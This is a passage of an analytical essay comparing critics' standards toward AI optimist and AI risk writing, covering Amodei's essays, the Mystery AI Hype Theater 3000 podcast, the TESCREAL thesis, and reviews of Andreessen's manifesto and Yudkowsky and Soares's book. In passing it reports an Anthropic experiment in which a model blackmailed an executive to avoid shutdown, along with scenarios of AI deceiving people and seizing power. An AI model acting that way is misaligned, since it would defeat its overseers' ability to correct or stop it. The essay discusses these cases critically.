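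The benefits essay has more numbers, and people could test them fairly easily if they knew when to start counting. The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. AI has now proved famous unsolved theorems, which is part of his definition, but the definition also includes writing extremely good novels, and people could argue for years about whether AI can do that. Amodei also admits in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the period without knowing it, because their studies wouldn't have run long enough.

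The most testable forecast in the danger essay is that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a prediction Amodei repeats from 2025. The word "could" makes it somewhat harder to refute, but by 2030 statisticians should be able to say whether anything like it has happened. His warning about weapons is harder to test, because several years without an attack might only mean that the safeguards had worked.

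### Objections to the benefits essay

Critics did examine how Amodei reached his forecast, which is evidence against the charge that optimist essays escape methodological criticism. Within weeks, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the biology publisher Asimov Press, replied that many bottlenecks in biology are physical, so intelligence alone won't remove them. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty (2024) points out that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which nearly all molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

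McCarty also thinks biologists lack the data an AI would need. They often can't tell whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. He quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with an experiment. To find a problem like that, a robot would have to notice the oily film on the dish.

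Some of McCarty's examples support Amodei's argument. He suggests replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one from a salt marsh in Georgia that divides every 9.4. Millions of AI geniuses might well find more improvements like that. But doubling the growth rate saves only a day or two per experiment, far less than a tenfold speed-up would. Amodei would have to rely on running far more experiments at once, and McCarty says most experiments are expensive.

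The critique is friendly. McCarty calls the vision inspiring and agrees with Amodei about what the main bottlenecks are. He also repeats the forecasts about cancer and lifespan without questioning them, though they are among the essay's boldest and he is well placed to examine them.

Ruxandra Teslo, another Asimov Press writer, was blunter about clinical trials. Amodei had suggested in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo called this kind of reasoning flawed and argued that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

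A stem-cell science blog reviewed Amodei's essay alongside Andreessen's manifesto in *How seriously should we take tech bro manifestos?* (2025). The reviewer doubted whether AI could have the original ideas needed to lead a laboratory, and warned that regenerative medicine needs regulation because some clinics prey on patients. These objections address Amodei's reasoning and policy, though "tech bro" describes the authors. The reviewer accepted Amodei's prediction of better control over stem cells as not far off. The blog had also relied on unreviewed evidence. Its editors later removed a short section on creativity because it drew on a preprint about which MIT had raised major concerns.

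The political scientist Henry Farrell attacks the premise that powerful AI is coming at all. In "The Engineer as Magus," published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he compares Amodei to Renaissance magicians who thought a sufficiently clever automaton might tap into the forces of the cosmos. Amodei believes that a simple objective and a lot of data can produce intelligence. Farrell calls this a "heroic bet" and says neuroscientists have rejected it because of what they know about brains. He does not question Amodei's motives, and describes him as about as honest and well-intentioned as anyone in that job can be.

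Farrell doubted that systems like today's language models would ever really reason, a view that is hard to maintain after this year's mathematical proofs. He also predicted that the perceived value of the technology would crash "sooner rather than later," which is no easier to test than Amodei's forecast. But he was right to question whether powerful AI would arrive, because Amodei's detailed argument about biology would be irrelevant if it never did.

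McCarty and Farrell asked whether Amodei had the facts right, as did Cowen in his short post on Marginal Revolution. None of them asked for a formal model or complained about the lack of peer review.

### Complaints from people who fear AI more

Much of the methodological criticism of the danger essay came from people who thought Amodei wasn't worried enough. Early in the essay he warns against "doomerism," by which he means quasi-religious thinking about the risks, and says that some alarmists called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, considered this a slur. He also noted that Amodei, who complains about language that sounds like science fiction, opens with a scene from the film *Contact*.

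Mowshowitz's more substantial complaint is that Amodei misrepresents the pessimists' argument. According to Amodei, they argue that an AI trained on many kinds of task will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will therefore seek power in the real world. He replies that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He adds that they assume, without saying so, that the AI will be obsessed with "a single, coherent, narrow goal," whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

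Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the number of goals makes no difference. Theorists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because the maths is easier, but an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would find power just as useful. He is right about that, and Amodei shouldn't have presented a simplification as the pessimists' hidden assumption. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology* says instead that pessimists do expect single-minded behaviour, but have reached that conclusion through careful argument.

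Yudkowsky's reply doesn't refute Amodei's doubt, expressed after years of studying real AI systems, that they pursue their goals in such a calculating way. Mowshowitz responds by predicting that AI's humanlike quirks will disappear as it becomes more capable, much as they do when people become very good at something. The models available so far can't settle whether he is right.

Amodei claims to hold optimists and pessimists to the same standard, writing in a footnote that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons." His own prediction of a tenfold speed-up in biology also rests on a conceptual argument, but he calls it a guess, and he objects that pessimists treat their arguments as proof. He therefore mostly meets his own standard, although his objection doesn't apply to pessimists who also say they are guessing.

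### One laboratory, two forecasts

A writer at the University of Virginia who follows AI and biology was kinder to the danger essay. The post *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026) praises Amodei for being specific and accepts his argument about motive and ability. According to the post, an AI could not only recite facts but also coach a malicious person through "the messy parts" of the work. The writer doesn't ask how likely an attack is or where the estimate of doubled or tripled success comes from.

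McCarty's standard can apply to both essays. If experiments fail because of rubber gaskets, an amateur trying to make a weapon should have the same trouble as a biologist looking for a cure. And if an AI can talk the amateur through such problems, it can presumably help the biologist too. A reader who dismisses one forecast because laboratory work is difficult should at least have less confidence in the other.

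Critics have a good reason not to mark the two essays down equally, since they can consistently doubt that AI will cure most diseases and still fear that it will help someone carry out a biological attack. An attacker needs to succeed only once and might use an existing disease, whereas curing most diseases takes many new discoveries, followed by trials and delivery to patients.

### Motive and policy

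Other critics focused on why Amodei wrote the second essay. Quartz wrote that it "also reads as a positioning statement," meaning that it helps set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, describes a familiar suspicion that Amodei stirs up fear to protect his market position or slow down his rivals, and rejects it. Amodei had worried about the opposite suspicion in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits. Since people can call either essay marketing, the accusation doesn't help a reader decide which one to believe.

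Reviewers disagreed about Amodei's policy proposals. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Mowshowitz thought the remedies were far too weak. Amodei wanted to start with laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable."

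Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said people should act as if the situation might be very dangerous unless they had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In the essay, Amodei says much stronger action should require stronger evidence of danger. The change is real, but Amodei explains it by saying that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept considerable costs itself, whereas a law imposes costs on companies that don't believe in the risk.

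By June 2026 some people thought Amodei had asked for too much. Anthropic had taken down its Fable 5 model after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. An anonymous biologist wrote in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that the company had partly brought its troubles on itself, pointing to an essay in which Amodei compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for regulation. This is a criticism of policy. Mechanize sponsored the post, but that doesn't make the biologist wrong.

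In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed letting governments block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests.

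Sacks's charge is mainly about motive, since it leaves open whether a 60-day wait would make anyone safer. Showing that the rules would cost Anthropic less than its competitors could turn it into a testable claim about the policy. Two earlier state laws that Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they at least don't burden small rivals. Support from the heads of competing companies makes a plot to benefit Anthropic alone less likely, but those companies could still share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

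### What else changed between the essays

The two essays differ in more than outlook. They appeared 15 months apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time. Amodei reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in about a year, which gave people more reason to suspect his motives whatever he wrote. The essays also drew different critics, since biologists could judge the first essay's forecast about biology, and people who had spent years on AI risk were likely to notice what the second said about them.

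The request for laws may matter most. Amodei also made political proposals in 2024, including one to deny advanced chips to hostile countries, but his forecast about curing diseases didn't require AI companies to do anything. In 2026 he asked for laws that would bind those companies, and anyone who expected the laws to harm their interests had a reason to attack both him and his plan.

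## AI ethics scholars on doom and promotion: Bender, Hanna and Gebru

Most of Amodei's critics wrote about only one of his two essays. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, have spent years attacking both AI optimists and pessimists. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they read aloud passages from a text about AI and criticize them, with a lot of jokes and swearing. The episodes therefore show which texts they chose and what they disliked in each.

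Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna directs research. Gebru has also stood in for Bender on the podcast. All three worry mainly about what companies and governments already do with AI, such as watching people or cutting jobs, and regard superintelligence as a fantasy. Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con* (2025), criticises a Senate forum where participants had to give their probability of doom. It also criticises Koko, a mental-health service that tried out chatbot replies on people seeking support.

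### What the podcast covers

Sorting the episodes by main target is one way to compare their interest in the two sides. The sorting here uses the published descriptions and ignores the news items at the end. An episode counts as optimist if its main target is a text promising broad benefits from AI. It counts as risk if the target is a text or event warning that AI may deceive people, escape control or cause a catastrophe. Episodes about anything else, such as a product, a school policy or a round-up of news, go into a third group.

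The count covers 70 numbered episodes, drawn from lists published between December 2025 and December 2026. These are episodes 15 to 72 and the 12 recorded from May to November 2026, so the first 14 and a few from early 2026 are missing. Four episodes are clearly about optimist texts: Andreessen's manifesto, the book *Superagency*, Sam Altman's blog post "Reflections," and a pair of 2026 essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Four are clearly about risk texts or events: *AI 2027*, a panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, a journal article on deception by AI, and a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities. Another 55 are in the third group.

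The remaining seven episodes are unclear. Four lean towards the optimist group, including one on an essay that declared human-level AI already here, a claim more about ability than benefit. Two lean towards risk. One is about congressional hearings, and the other, according to Bender and Hanna in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, is about Democrats courting the tech industry and "AI safety" campaigners. The seventh combines Altman's claim that the singularity has begun with a news story about rogue OpenAI models. Counting the other six by the side they lean towards gives eight optimist episodes and six risk episodes.

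Bender and Hanna don't ignore optimists. They started the podcast because an essay by a Google vice-president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had made them so angry. But a programme about hype will mostly criticise companies and their products, so the count can't measure critics in general. The numbers are also small enough that another reader could reverse the order by classifying two or three episodes differently. And the count includes fact-checking and insults without separating them.

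### Objections to the manifesto and to *AI 2027*

Gebru and Hanna read Andreessen's manifesto, which presents technology and markets as the cure for nearly every material problem, in April 2024. A year later, Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, read *AI 2027*. Their main objections fall into five kinds:

| Kind | The manifesto | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | It has no citations, only a list of admired people, one of them fictional. | It shows no source for the computing power of future models or for what training produces. |
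| Evidence | The internet didn't end loneliness, and vaccines didn't end pandemics. Average gains hide wars and genocides. | The numbers are made up. The politics is unrealistic, with no unions and a president unlike Trump. |
| Definitions | Productivity growth is not the same thing as technological progress. | "Understands," "drives" and "psychology" make text generators sound like minds. |
| Motive | Investors who praise free markets live off government money. | The authors wrote it to influence policy, with Trump's allies in the tech industry in mind. |
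| Ideology | It promotes eugenics, colonialism and fascism. | It is hostile to China and dreams of colonising space. |

Both texts therefore received methodological criticism as well as attacks on their authors' politics. Some of the objections are better than others.

Hanna studies protest movements, and her objection to the politics of *AI 2027* is one of the more useful. In the scenario, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. Hanna said this is small for the city, where she recalled 300,000 people marching against the Iraq War, and that people usually protest about jobs and the economy, not about a technology itself. The podcast's description of the November 2026 elections, in which voters widely rejected new data centres, fits her view that people mobilise over what affects them. She identifies a real weakness in the scenario, though it doesn't bear on how fast AI will improve.

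Hanna's point about productivity is weaker. Andreessen writes that economists measure technological progress as productivity growth. Hanna called this wrong because productivity is output relative to inputs and can also change with the supply of labour. Andreessen doesn't mention that the measure is rough, but economists do often use one version of productivity growth, the output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, to measure technological progress.

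The argument about the word "understands" is harder to settle. A footnote in *AI 2027* invites doubtful readers to substitute "behaves as if it understands." Bender answered that the difference matters because people who know they are reading synthetic text will treat it differently from people who believe a mind wrote it. She is right about readers, but the plot of *AI 2027* depends on what the AIs do, and a system could take power even if it only behaved as if it wanted it.

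Hanna's most revealing complaint is about computing power. In *AI 2027*, the first new model takes 150 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. Hanna asked where the estimate came from and said she didn't think she saw any sources. *AI 2027* came with several background documents, including a forecast of computing power. Bender mentioned that such documents existed, and they briefly opened the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Hanna mistook FutureSearch, a forecasting company listed among its authors, for an AI model. Bender wasn't sure whether it was people, and suggested going back to "this main stupid thing."

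Two months later, titotal published the errors in that forecast's model. Bender and Hanna had called the numbers made up, which was partly right, but that criticism didn't require reading the document. They didn't want to go further. Hanna said she didn't want to debate people whose every assumption she found absurd, and Bender said she and Hanna aimed to ridicule those people.

Gebru and Hanna weren't much more patient with the manifesto. Andreessen writes that developed societies are losing population "all over the world, across cultures." They took this as a coded version of the "great replacement" theory, in which non-white people displace white people. Some people who worry about birth rates do believe that theory, but Andreessen's sentence also covers countries such as Japan and South Korea, and Gebru and Hanna didn't explain why "across cultures" should mean white.

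In another passage Andreessen says that slowing AI down will cost lives, and calls this a form of murder. Gebru took this to be the argument that it is wrong to prevent trillions of future digital people from existing. Hanna corrected her, saying that Andreessen means people in the present or near future whom AI could have saved. Hanna still thought it was "fake murder," but the two claims need different rebuttals, because the one about digital people depends on a disputed theory of ethics and Andreessen's depends on whether AI will in fact cure patients.

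### The same faults on both sides

*Superagency* (2025), an optimist book by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the writer Greg Beato, is a better test of Bender and Hanna's consistency. It has footnotes, and Bender and Hanna prepared carefully, with Bender taking 15 pages of notes.

Bender and Hanna have objected to unexplained figures in AI promotion, in a doom scenario and in a forecast from an AI company's head of policy. Hoffman and Beato claim that technology will "invariably contribute 30 to 80%" of any effective solution to problems such as healthcare or clean energy. In *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'*, Bender and Hanna (2025) asked where the numbers came from and pointed out that the claim has no footnote. They said much the same about the numbers in the doom scenario *AI 2027*. In May 2026, Hanna also dismissed a forecast by Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and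 heads its policy work, that there is at least a 60 percent chance AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

They were consistent about peer review too. When Hoffman and Beato praised AI developers for publishing white papers about their tests, Bender said white papers are a way of "skirting peer review." In 2024, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 had accused Google DeepMind of using a preprint server for the same purpose when it released a paper on whether language models might deceive people. Another episode attacked an article on AI deception even though it had passed peer review at the journal *Patterns*.

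The third fault shared by doom and promotion is weak testing. Bender thought Hoffman and Beato were wrong to admire how AI companies evaluate their models. A year later, the AI researcher David Krueger said on Sanders's panel that AI had kept exceeding expectations throughout his career. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, replied that such claims rest on benchmarks. On one coding benchmark, the best score had risen from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent. Hanna doubted that the test measured the work programmers really do, and Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data, so a high score could mislead investors and pessimists alike.

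Some of their best criticism of *Superagency* was more specific than most of their criticism of *AI 2027*. Early in the book, Hoffman and Beato say that language models have no common-sense reasoning and no grounded model of the world. They then propose uses that seem to require both, such as an always-available therapist for $19.99 a month. They also suggest that AI could translate the calls of endangered animals so that people would know what the animals need. Bender, a linguist, objected that sounds can't reveal meaning without other evidence of what they refer to. She added that biologists already know what most endangered species need, which is a place to live. Polis, the book's example of AI helping citizens to deliberate, groups people by how they react to one another's statements and doesn't process text at all.

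Hanna and a guest also discussed motives on both sides. Hanna called *Superagency* a "death rattle," an attempt by an investor in OpenAI to keep other investors from losing their nerve. In the episode on Sanders, guest Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, said that effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender concluded that neither side represents most people on the planet. In "Reflections," a post marking two years of ChatGPT, Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build human-level AI. The episode on that post also discussed the record test score of the company's new model. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Sam Altman's Fever Dream*, describe both the post and the score as "truly fantastical stories."

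Bender and Hanna don't always meet their own standards. Krueger said that AI companies were using AI to write almost all their code and were now trying to automate research. Hanna called this bullshit and asked for his evidence. The request was fair, but METR's findings at Anthropic six months later supported his claim about research. When Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender replied that it was never going to happen, and gave no more evidence than he had. Later in the same episode, Hanna said that AI investments make up 75 percent of the world economy. That can't be right, because investment of every kind is only about a quarter of world output. She may have been thinking of the stock market, and people misspeak in live conversation, but that applies to the panelists too.

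Maréchal also asked whether there was any evidence for a story told by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about an AI that blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. There was, because Anthropic had published the experiment. Bender objected, more persuasively, that the company had staged a piece of interactive fiction and the model had continued it. It is debatable what the experiment shows about real behaviour, and Tegmark did tell the story rather as if the executive were a real person.

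### The TESCREAL thesis

Behind many of these objections is a theory about where both kinds of writing come from. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres set it out in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), an article in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to improve people beyond their natural limits;
- extropianism, a 1990s movement for boundless growth and expansion;
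- singularitarianism, which expects machines more intelligent than people to transform the world suddenly;
- cosmism, which in its modern form wants to spread intelligence through space;
- rationalism, the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason better;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their account, eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock, transhumanists want to create a superior species, and the people trying to build human-level AI have inherited the project and some of its prejudices. Torres once belonged to these circles. Gebru has said they began with a paper about human-level AI and invented the acronym because they kept having to explain what each person believed.

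On this view, optimists and pessimists are arguing within the same ideological camp. Gebru pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make existential risk an academic subject, were both on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. She thinks such people alternate between utopian and apocalyptic thinking and are now in an apocalyptic phase. Andreessen lists existential risk among his enemies, but Gebru still puts him in this camp because he too wants endless growth and a future in space. Bender and Hanna used the same idea against *AI 2027*. They laughed at a passage in which a superhuman AI calculates how much of the reachable universe it would lose by delaying space colonisation, because the authors had given the machine their own longtermist beliefs.

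The history is partly right. The mailing list existed, many of the same people and donors appear in several movements, and the promise of paradise and the threat of extinction both assume that a machine can become far more capable than people. Several critics object to the conclusions Gebru and Torres draw from it. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, called the thesis a conspiracy theory in 2023 and said it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that Gebru and Torres treat separate movements as one and take philosophers' thought experiments out of context.

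Membership is also vague. Gebru says that some people don't fit exactly into one of the seven movements but are "sort of like around them all the time." This makes the thesis hard to test, since Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it, both count as evidence for the bundle. Bender and Hanna have objected to a similar grouping by Hoffman and Beato, who separate "doomers," who fear extinction, from "gloomers," who worry about present harms, but later treat them as one camp that wants to stop everything. Bender and Hanna assume that they are gloomers and complained that this misrepresents what they would ask for.

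Sanders doesn't fit the thesis easily. He is a socialist who has spent his career on wages and unions, with no obvious connection to the extropians. Maréchal said she had asked around Washington and nobody could tell her why he had come to fear superintelligence. Bender and Hanna didn't consider that he might have heard the argument and found it convincing. Gebru and Torres could answer that their thesis is about where an idea comes from and who pays to spread it, and that people from other backgrounds can come to believe it too. That is reasonable, but then the idea's origins can't explain why people believe it.

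A claim's origins also don't show whether it is true. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and their methods still work. Judging a forecast that AI will cure cancer, or kill everyone, requires evidence about biology, computers and institutions, no matter who first made the forecast.

### Scrutiny or dismissal

Treating both sides as one ideology can still be fair when they share a premise, as in one argument from Gebru and Torres. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for safety by comparing it with what it is supposed to do. A system meant to do anything at all has no such specification, so in their view nobody can properly test it, and researchers should build tools for defined tasks instead. The argument applies both to Andreessen's "universal problem solver" and to a laboratory that promises to build superintelligence safely. It involves no claim about anyone's motives,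 and a person who fears extinction could accept all of it. A defender of general-purpose AI could reply that developers can at least test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons.

The other premise Bender and Hanna attack is that language models are on the way to general intelligence. If such systems only produced plausible text, Bender and Hanna could reject the manifesto and *AI 2027* together without studying either in detail. But their claim about what AI can do has held up poorly, since systems that Bender calls "synthetic text extruding machines" have now proved famous theorems. Someone who accepts that has to look at the two arguments separately, because a very capable AI might bring the benefits without the catastrophe, or the catastrophe without the benefits.

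Bender and Hanna hold both sides to much the same standards on sources, numbers and peer review, so the charge that critics spare the optimists does not apply to them. When they turn to ideology, they mostly dismiss both sides. This affects the two sides differently, because *Superagency* got an hour of specific objections that Hoffman and Beato could answer or accept, whereas the people who wrote *AI 2027* learned very little about their model.

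The dismissal also has consequences for policy. Maréchal said that colleagues in progressive non-profits want to work with people who fear extinction, since the same rules might reduce both discrimination and catastrophe. She told them this was impossible because the catastrophe is made up. Hanna added that the subject crowds out laws on discrimination and labour protections, which does real harm if legislators have time for only one AI bill. But a rule requiring companies to let outsiders test their systems could expose a biased hiring tool whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, and its supporters wouldn't have to agree on why they wanted it.

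## Press reviews of the Techno-Optimist Manifesto and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Journalists had been criticising Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for six months by the time Gebru and Hanna devoted a podcast episode to it. In autumn 2025 the press reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicting human extinction. Both texts make sweeping claims on thin evidence, so their reviews are a good test of whether journalists demand more from pessimists than optimists.

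### The manifesto's argument

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that only better technology can keep economic growth going forever. The other sources of growth are more people and more natural resources, but he says rich societies are losing population and resources have limits. He argues that free markets steer technology toward what people want and, as in his earlier essay on AI, that falling prices create new demand and new jobs. He sees no upper limit to this cycle.

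Andreessen expects AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver", to make the cycle run faster. He wants intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until physical goods are as cheap as pencils. He also lists his enemies, which he says are ideas and not people, including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and risk management.

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that growth needs technology, not that every new technology is worth having or that nobody should ever slow one down. Andreessen needs a separate argument to reach those conclusions about AI, which he covers in one short section.

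Andreessen's evidence is mostly a list of past successes, such as vaccines and air conditioning. The most specific finding he cites comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces. Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But the estimate measures how inventors and the public divide the gains, so it can't show whether a technology also does harm. In place of endnotes, he names 56 "patron saints" and tells readers to read their work.

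### What the manifesto's reviewers said

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, made the most methodical objections to the manifesto. He noted that Andreessen names 56 allies and no opponents, and says he believes in testing ideas empirically but cites no empirical studies. Marcus also listed things the manifesto leaves out, including Chernobyl, thalidomide and regulation's role in making air travel safe. Marcus calls himself a techno-optimist, so he wasn't objecting to the outlook.

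Marcus slightly overstated his case. Nordhaus's 2 percent figure does come from a study, though Andreessen doesn't name it. Marcus also said the manifesto was 11,000 words long, about twice its real length. But his main complaint is correct, and critics make the same one about AI-risk writing.

Lucas Ropek was much ruder in Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Is Wrong About Everything*. He called techno-optimists morons and thought Andreessen was too rich to understand how the world works. But he also questioned particular claims. Andreessen says productivity growth raises wages, and Ropek replied that there is no evidence for this in the United States and plenty against it. He added that the internet, which made Andreessen rich, came mostly from the Pentagon and publicly funded universities.

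In the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) complained that Andreessen was attacking straw men. Andreessen begins by saying that people are told to be angry and bitter about technology, and Meyer asked whether anyone really tells them that. He also asked who was calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. Meyer applied the same standard to the other side. He described Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as holding that generative AI has no good use at all, and called her view over the top and a mirror image of Andreessen's.

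Other writers concentrated on the enemies list. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said Andreessen would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped before the list. Vice objected that he never explains why the ideas on it are bad. He explains only one, the precautionary principle, which tells people to hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He says it would have prevented almost all progress since fire, and he blames it for the shortage of nuclear power.

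Several critics compared the manifesto to a religious text. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and called the manifesto a credo. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) called it a "catechism" and attacked Andreessen for borrowing from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian fascist. The religious comparison is partly an insult, but it also describes a real fault, since a creed lists what people should believe without giving reasons.

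The manifesto also contains a number that anyone could have checked, but Marcus, Ropek and Meyer did not mention it. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use roughly 9 kilowatts each on average. At that rate, eight billion people would use 72 trillion watts, and a thousand times that is about 40 percent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so using that much on Earth would make the planet dangerously hot even if it all came from clean nuclear power. Andreessen may have been thinking of a civilisation spread through space, or he may have chosen the number for effect.

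### Do the critics misunderstand economics?

James Pethokoukis, who had published a techno-optimist book two weeks before the manifesto, defended Andreessen in the Faster, Please! article *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. He picked three pieces as representative, including Ropek's. Another was Jemima Kelly's in the Financial Times, headlined "I read Andreessen's 'techno-optimist manifesto' so you don't have to." The third was a TechCrunch article whose headline was a question about when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person.

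Pethokoukis says that what Ropek called bad libertarian economics is standard economics. If a company keeps adding machines or workers without new technology, each addition eventually produces less than the one before. Long-run growth therefore has to come from better technology, which raises productivity and then incomes. He cites the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a standard textbook and Paul Krugman, who is not a libertarian.

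Pethokoukis is right about growth, but Ropek was asking who gets the money. If productivity rises by 2 percent a year and typical pay by 1 percent, then after 40 years productivity will have risen by about 120 percent and pay by about 50 percent. Pethokoukis could say that technology had made workers much better off, and Ropek could say that most of the gains had gone elsewhere. Ropek went too far in saying there was no evidence of any connection, and Pethokoukis's textbook sources don't show that higher incomes reach "everyone," which is the last step in his argument.

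Some of the manifesto's critics did know economics. The economist Joshua Gans argued that technology improves because pessimists point out what is wrong with it, and that a society of only techno-optimists might well end up with worse technology. Noah Smith, who also trained as an economist, agreed with much of the manifesto in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. But he distinguished the belief that there is a lot of useful technology left to discover from the belief that new technology will make the world better. Andreessen's examples support the first belief better than the second.

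Pethokoukis also says that people who share his outlook put the burden of proof on "the defender of stasis," while their opponents put it on whoever is taking the risk. That explains why he is comfortable with a manifesto that has no endnotes, but a reader who fears AI has no reason to accept his rule. Pethokoukis ends with motives, saying the critics are trapped in an ideology that treats every billionaire as a policy error.

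### The book's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. They expect machines to surpass people at both, because machines are faster, have perfect memories, and can copy and redesign themselves. Companies "grow" AI systems by training them instead of designing each part, so nobody can specify exactly what goals the systems will have. They argue that even a slight difference from human goals would be fatal, because people would have nothing to offer the AI in trade and it could use their atoms for something else.

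According to Astral Codex Ten, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has three parts: the basic case, a scenario and a plan. In the scenario, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which wipes out humanity. The plan is a worldwide ban under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without supervision, and an international coalition would destroy illegal data centres, from the air if necessary.

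Each chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with a parable. In one, alien birds argue over the right number of stones in a nest, which is meant to show how strange an AI's values could be. In another, Aztecs who have never heard of guns wait confidently for the Spanish. Several reviewers complained, as the Mechanize founders did, that the book has too much fiction and too little research.

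### What the book's reviewers said

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, has the most detailed objections. The reviewer says that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments instead. The reviewer also says their definition of intelligence assumes what they need to prove. If intelligence includes steering the world, any sufficiently intelligent machine will steer it by definition. But an economist can understand a market without running it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it.

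The reviewer's objection to the definition is a good one. The reviewer then relies on a weaker claim, that language models can't act and that the parts of an AI agent that plan and set goals are ordinary, understandable software. AI companies now train the models themselves to carry out long tasks, so the planning increasingly comes from the trained network, which nobody fully understands.

The reviewer also offers markets as a counterexample. Markets predict shortages and steer resources, and they grew without a designer, yet they made people rich. This shows that something powerful and poorly understood can be harmless. But markets are made of people and can't work unless those people survive, while an AI might not need people.

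Reason's reviewer does not ask for the same kind of evidence for optimistic claims. The review closes by saying that AI could bring "unprecedented prosperity" because tools for thinking would help people as engines have. That is an analogy, much like the parables. Saying that AI "could" bring prosperity is more modest than saying extinction is certain, and engines did make people richer. Still, a reader who took the review's opening demand for evidence seriously would want figures.

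Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip an essential step. He accepts that AI has developed faster than expected and that no one fully understands it, but he can't find an explanation of why safeguards must fail or why people would necessarily die. His question is fair, because having only one try would make a failure final but not certain.

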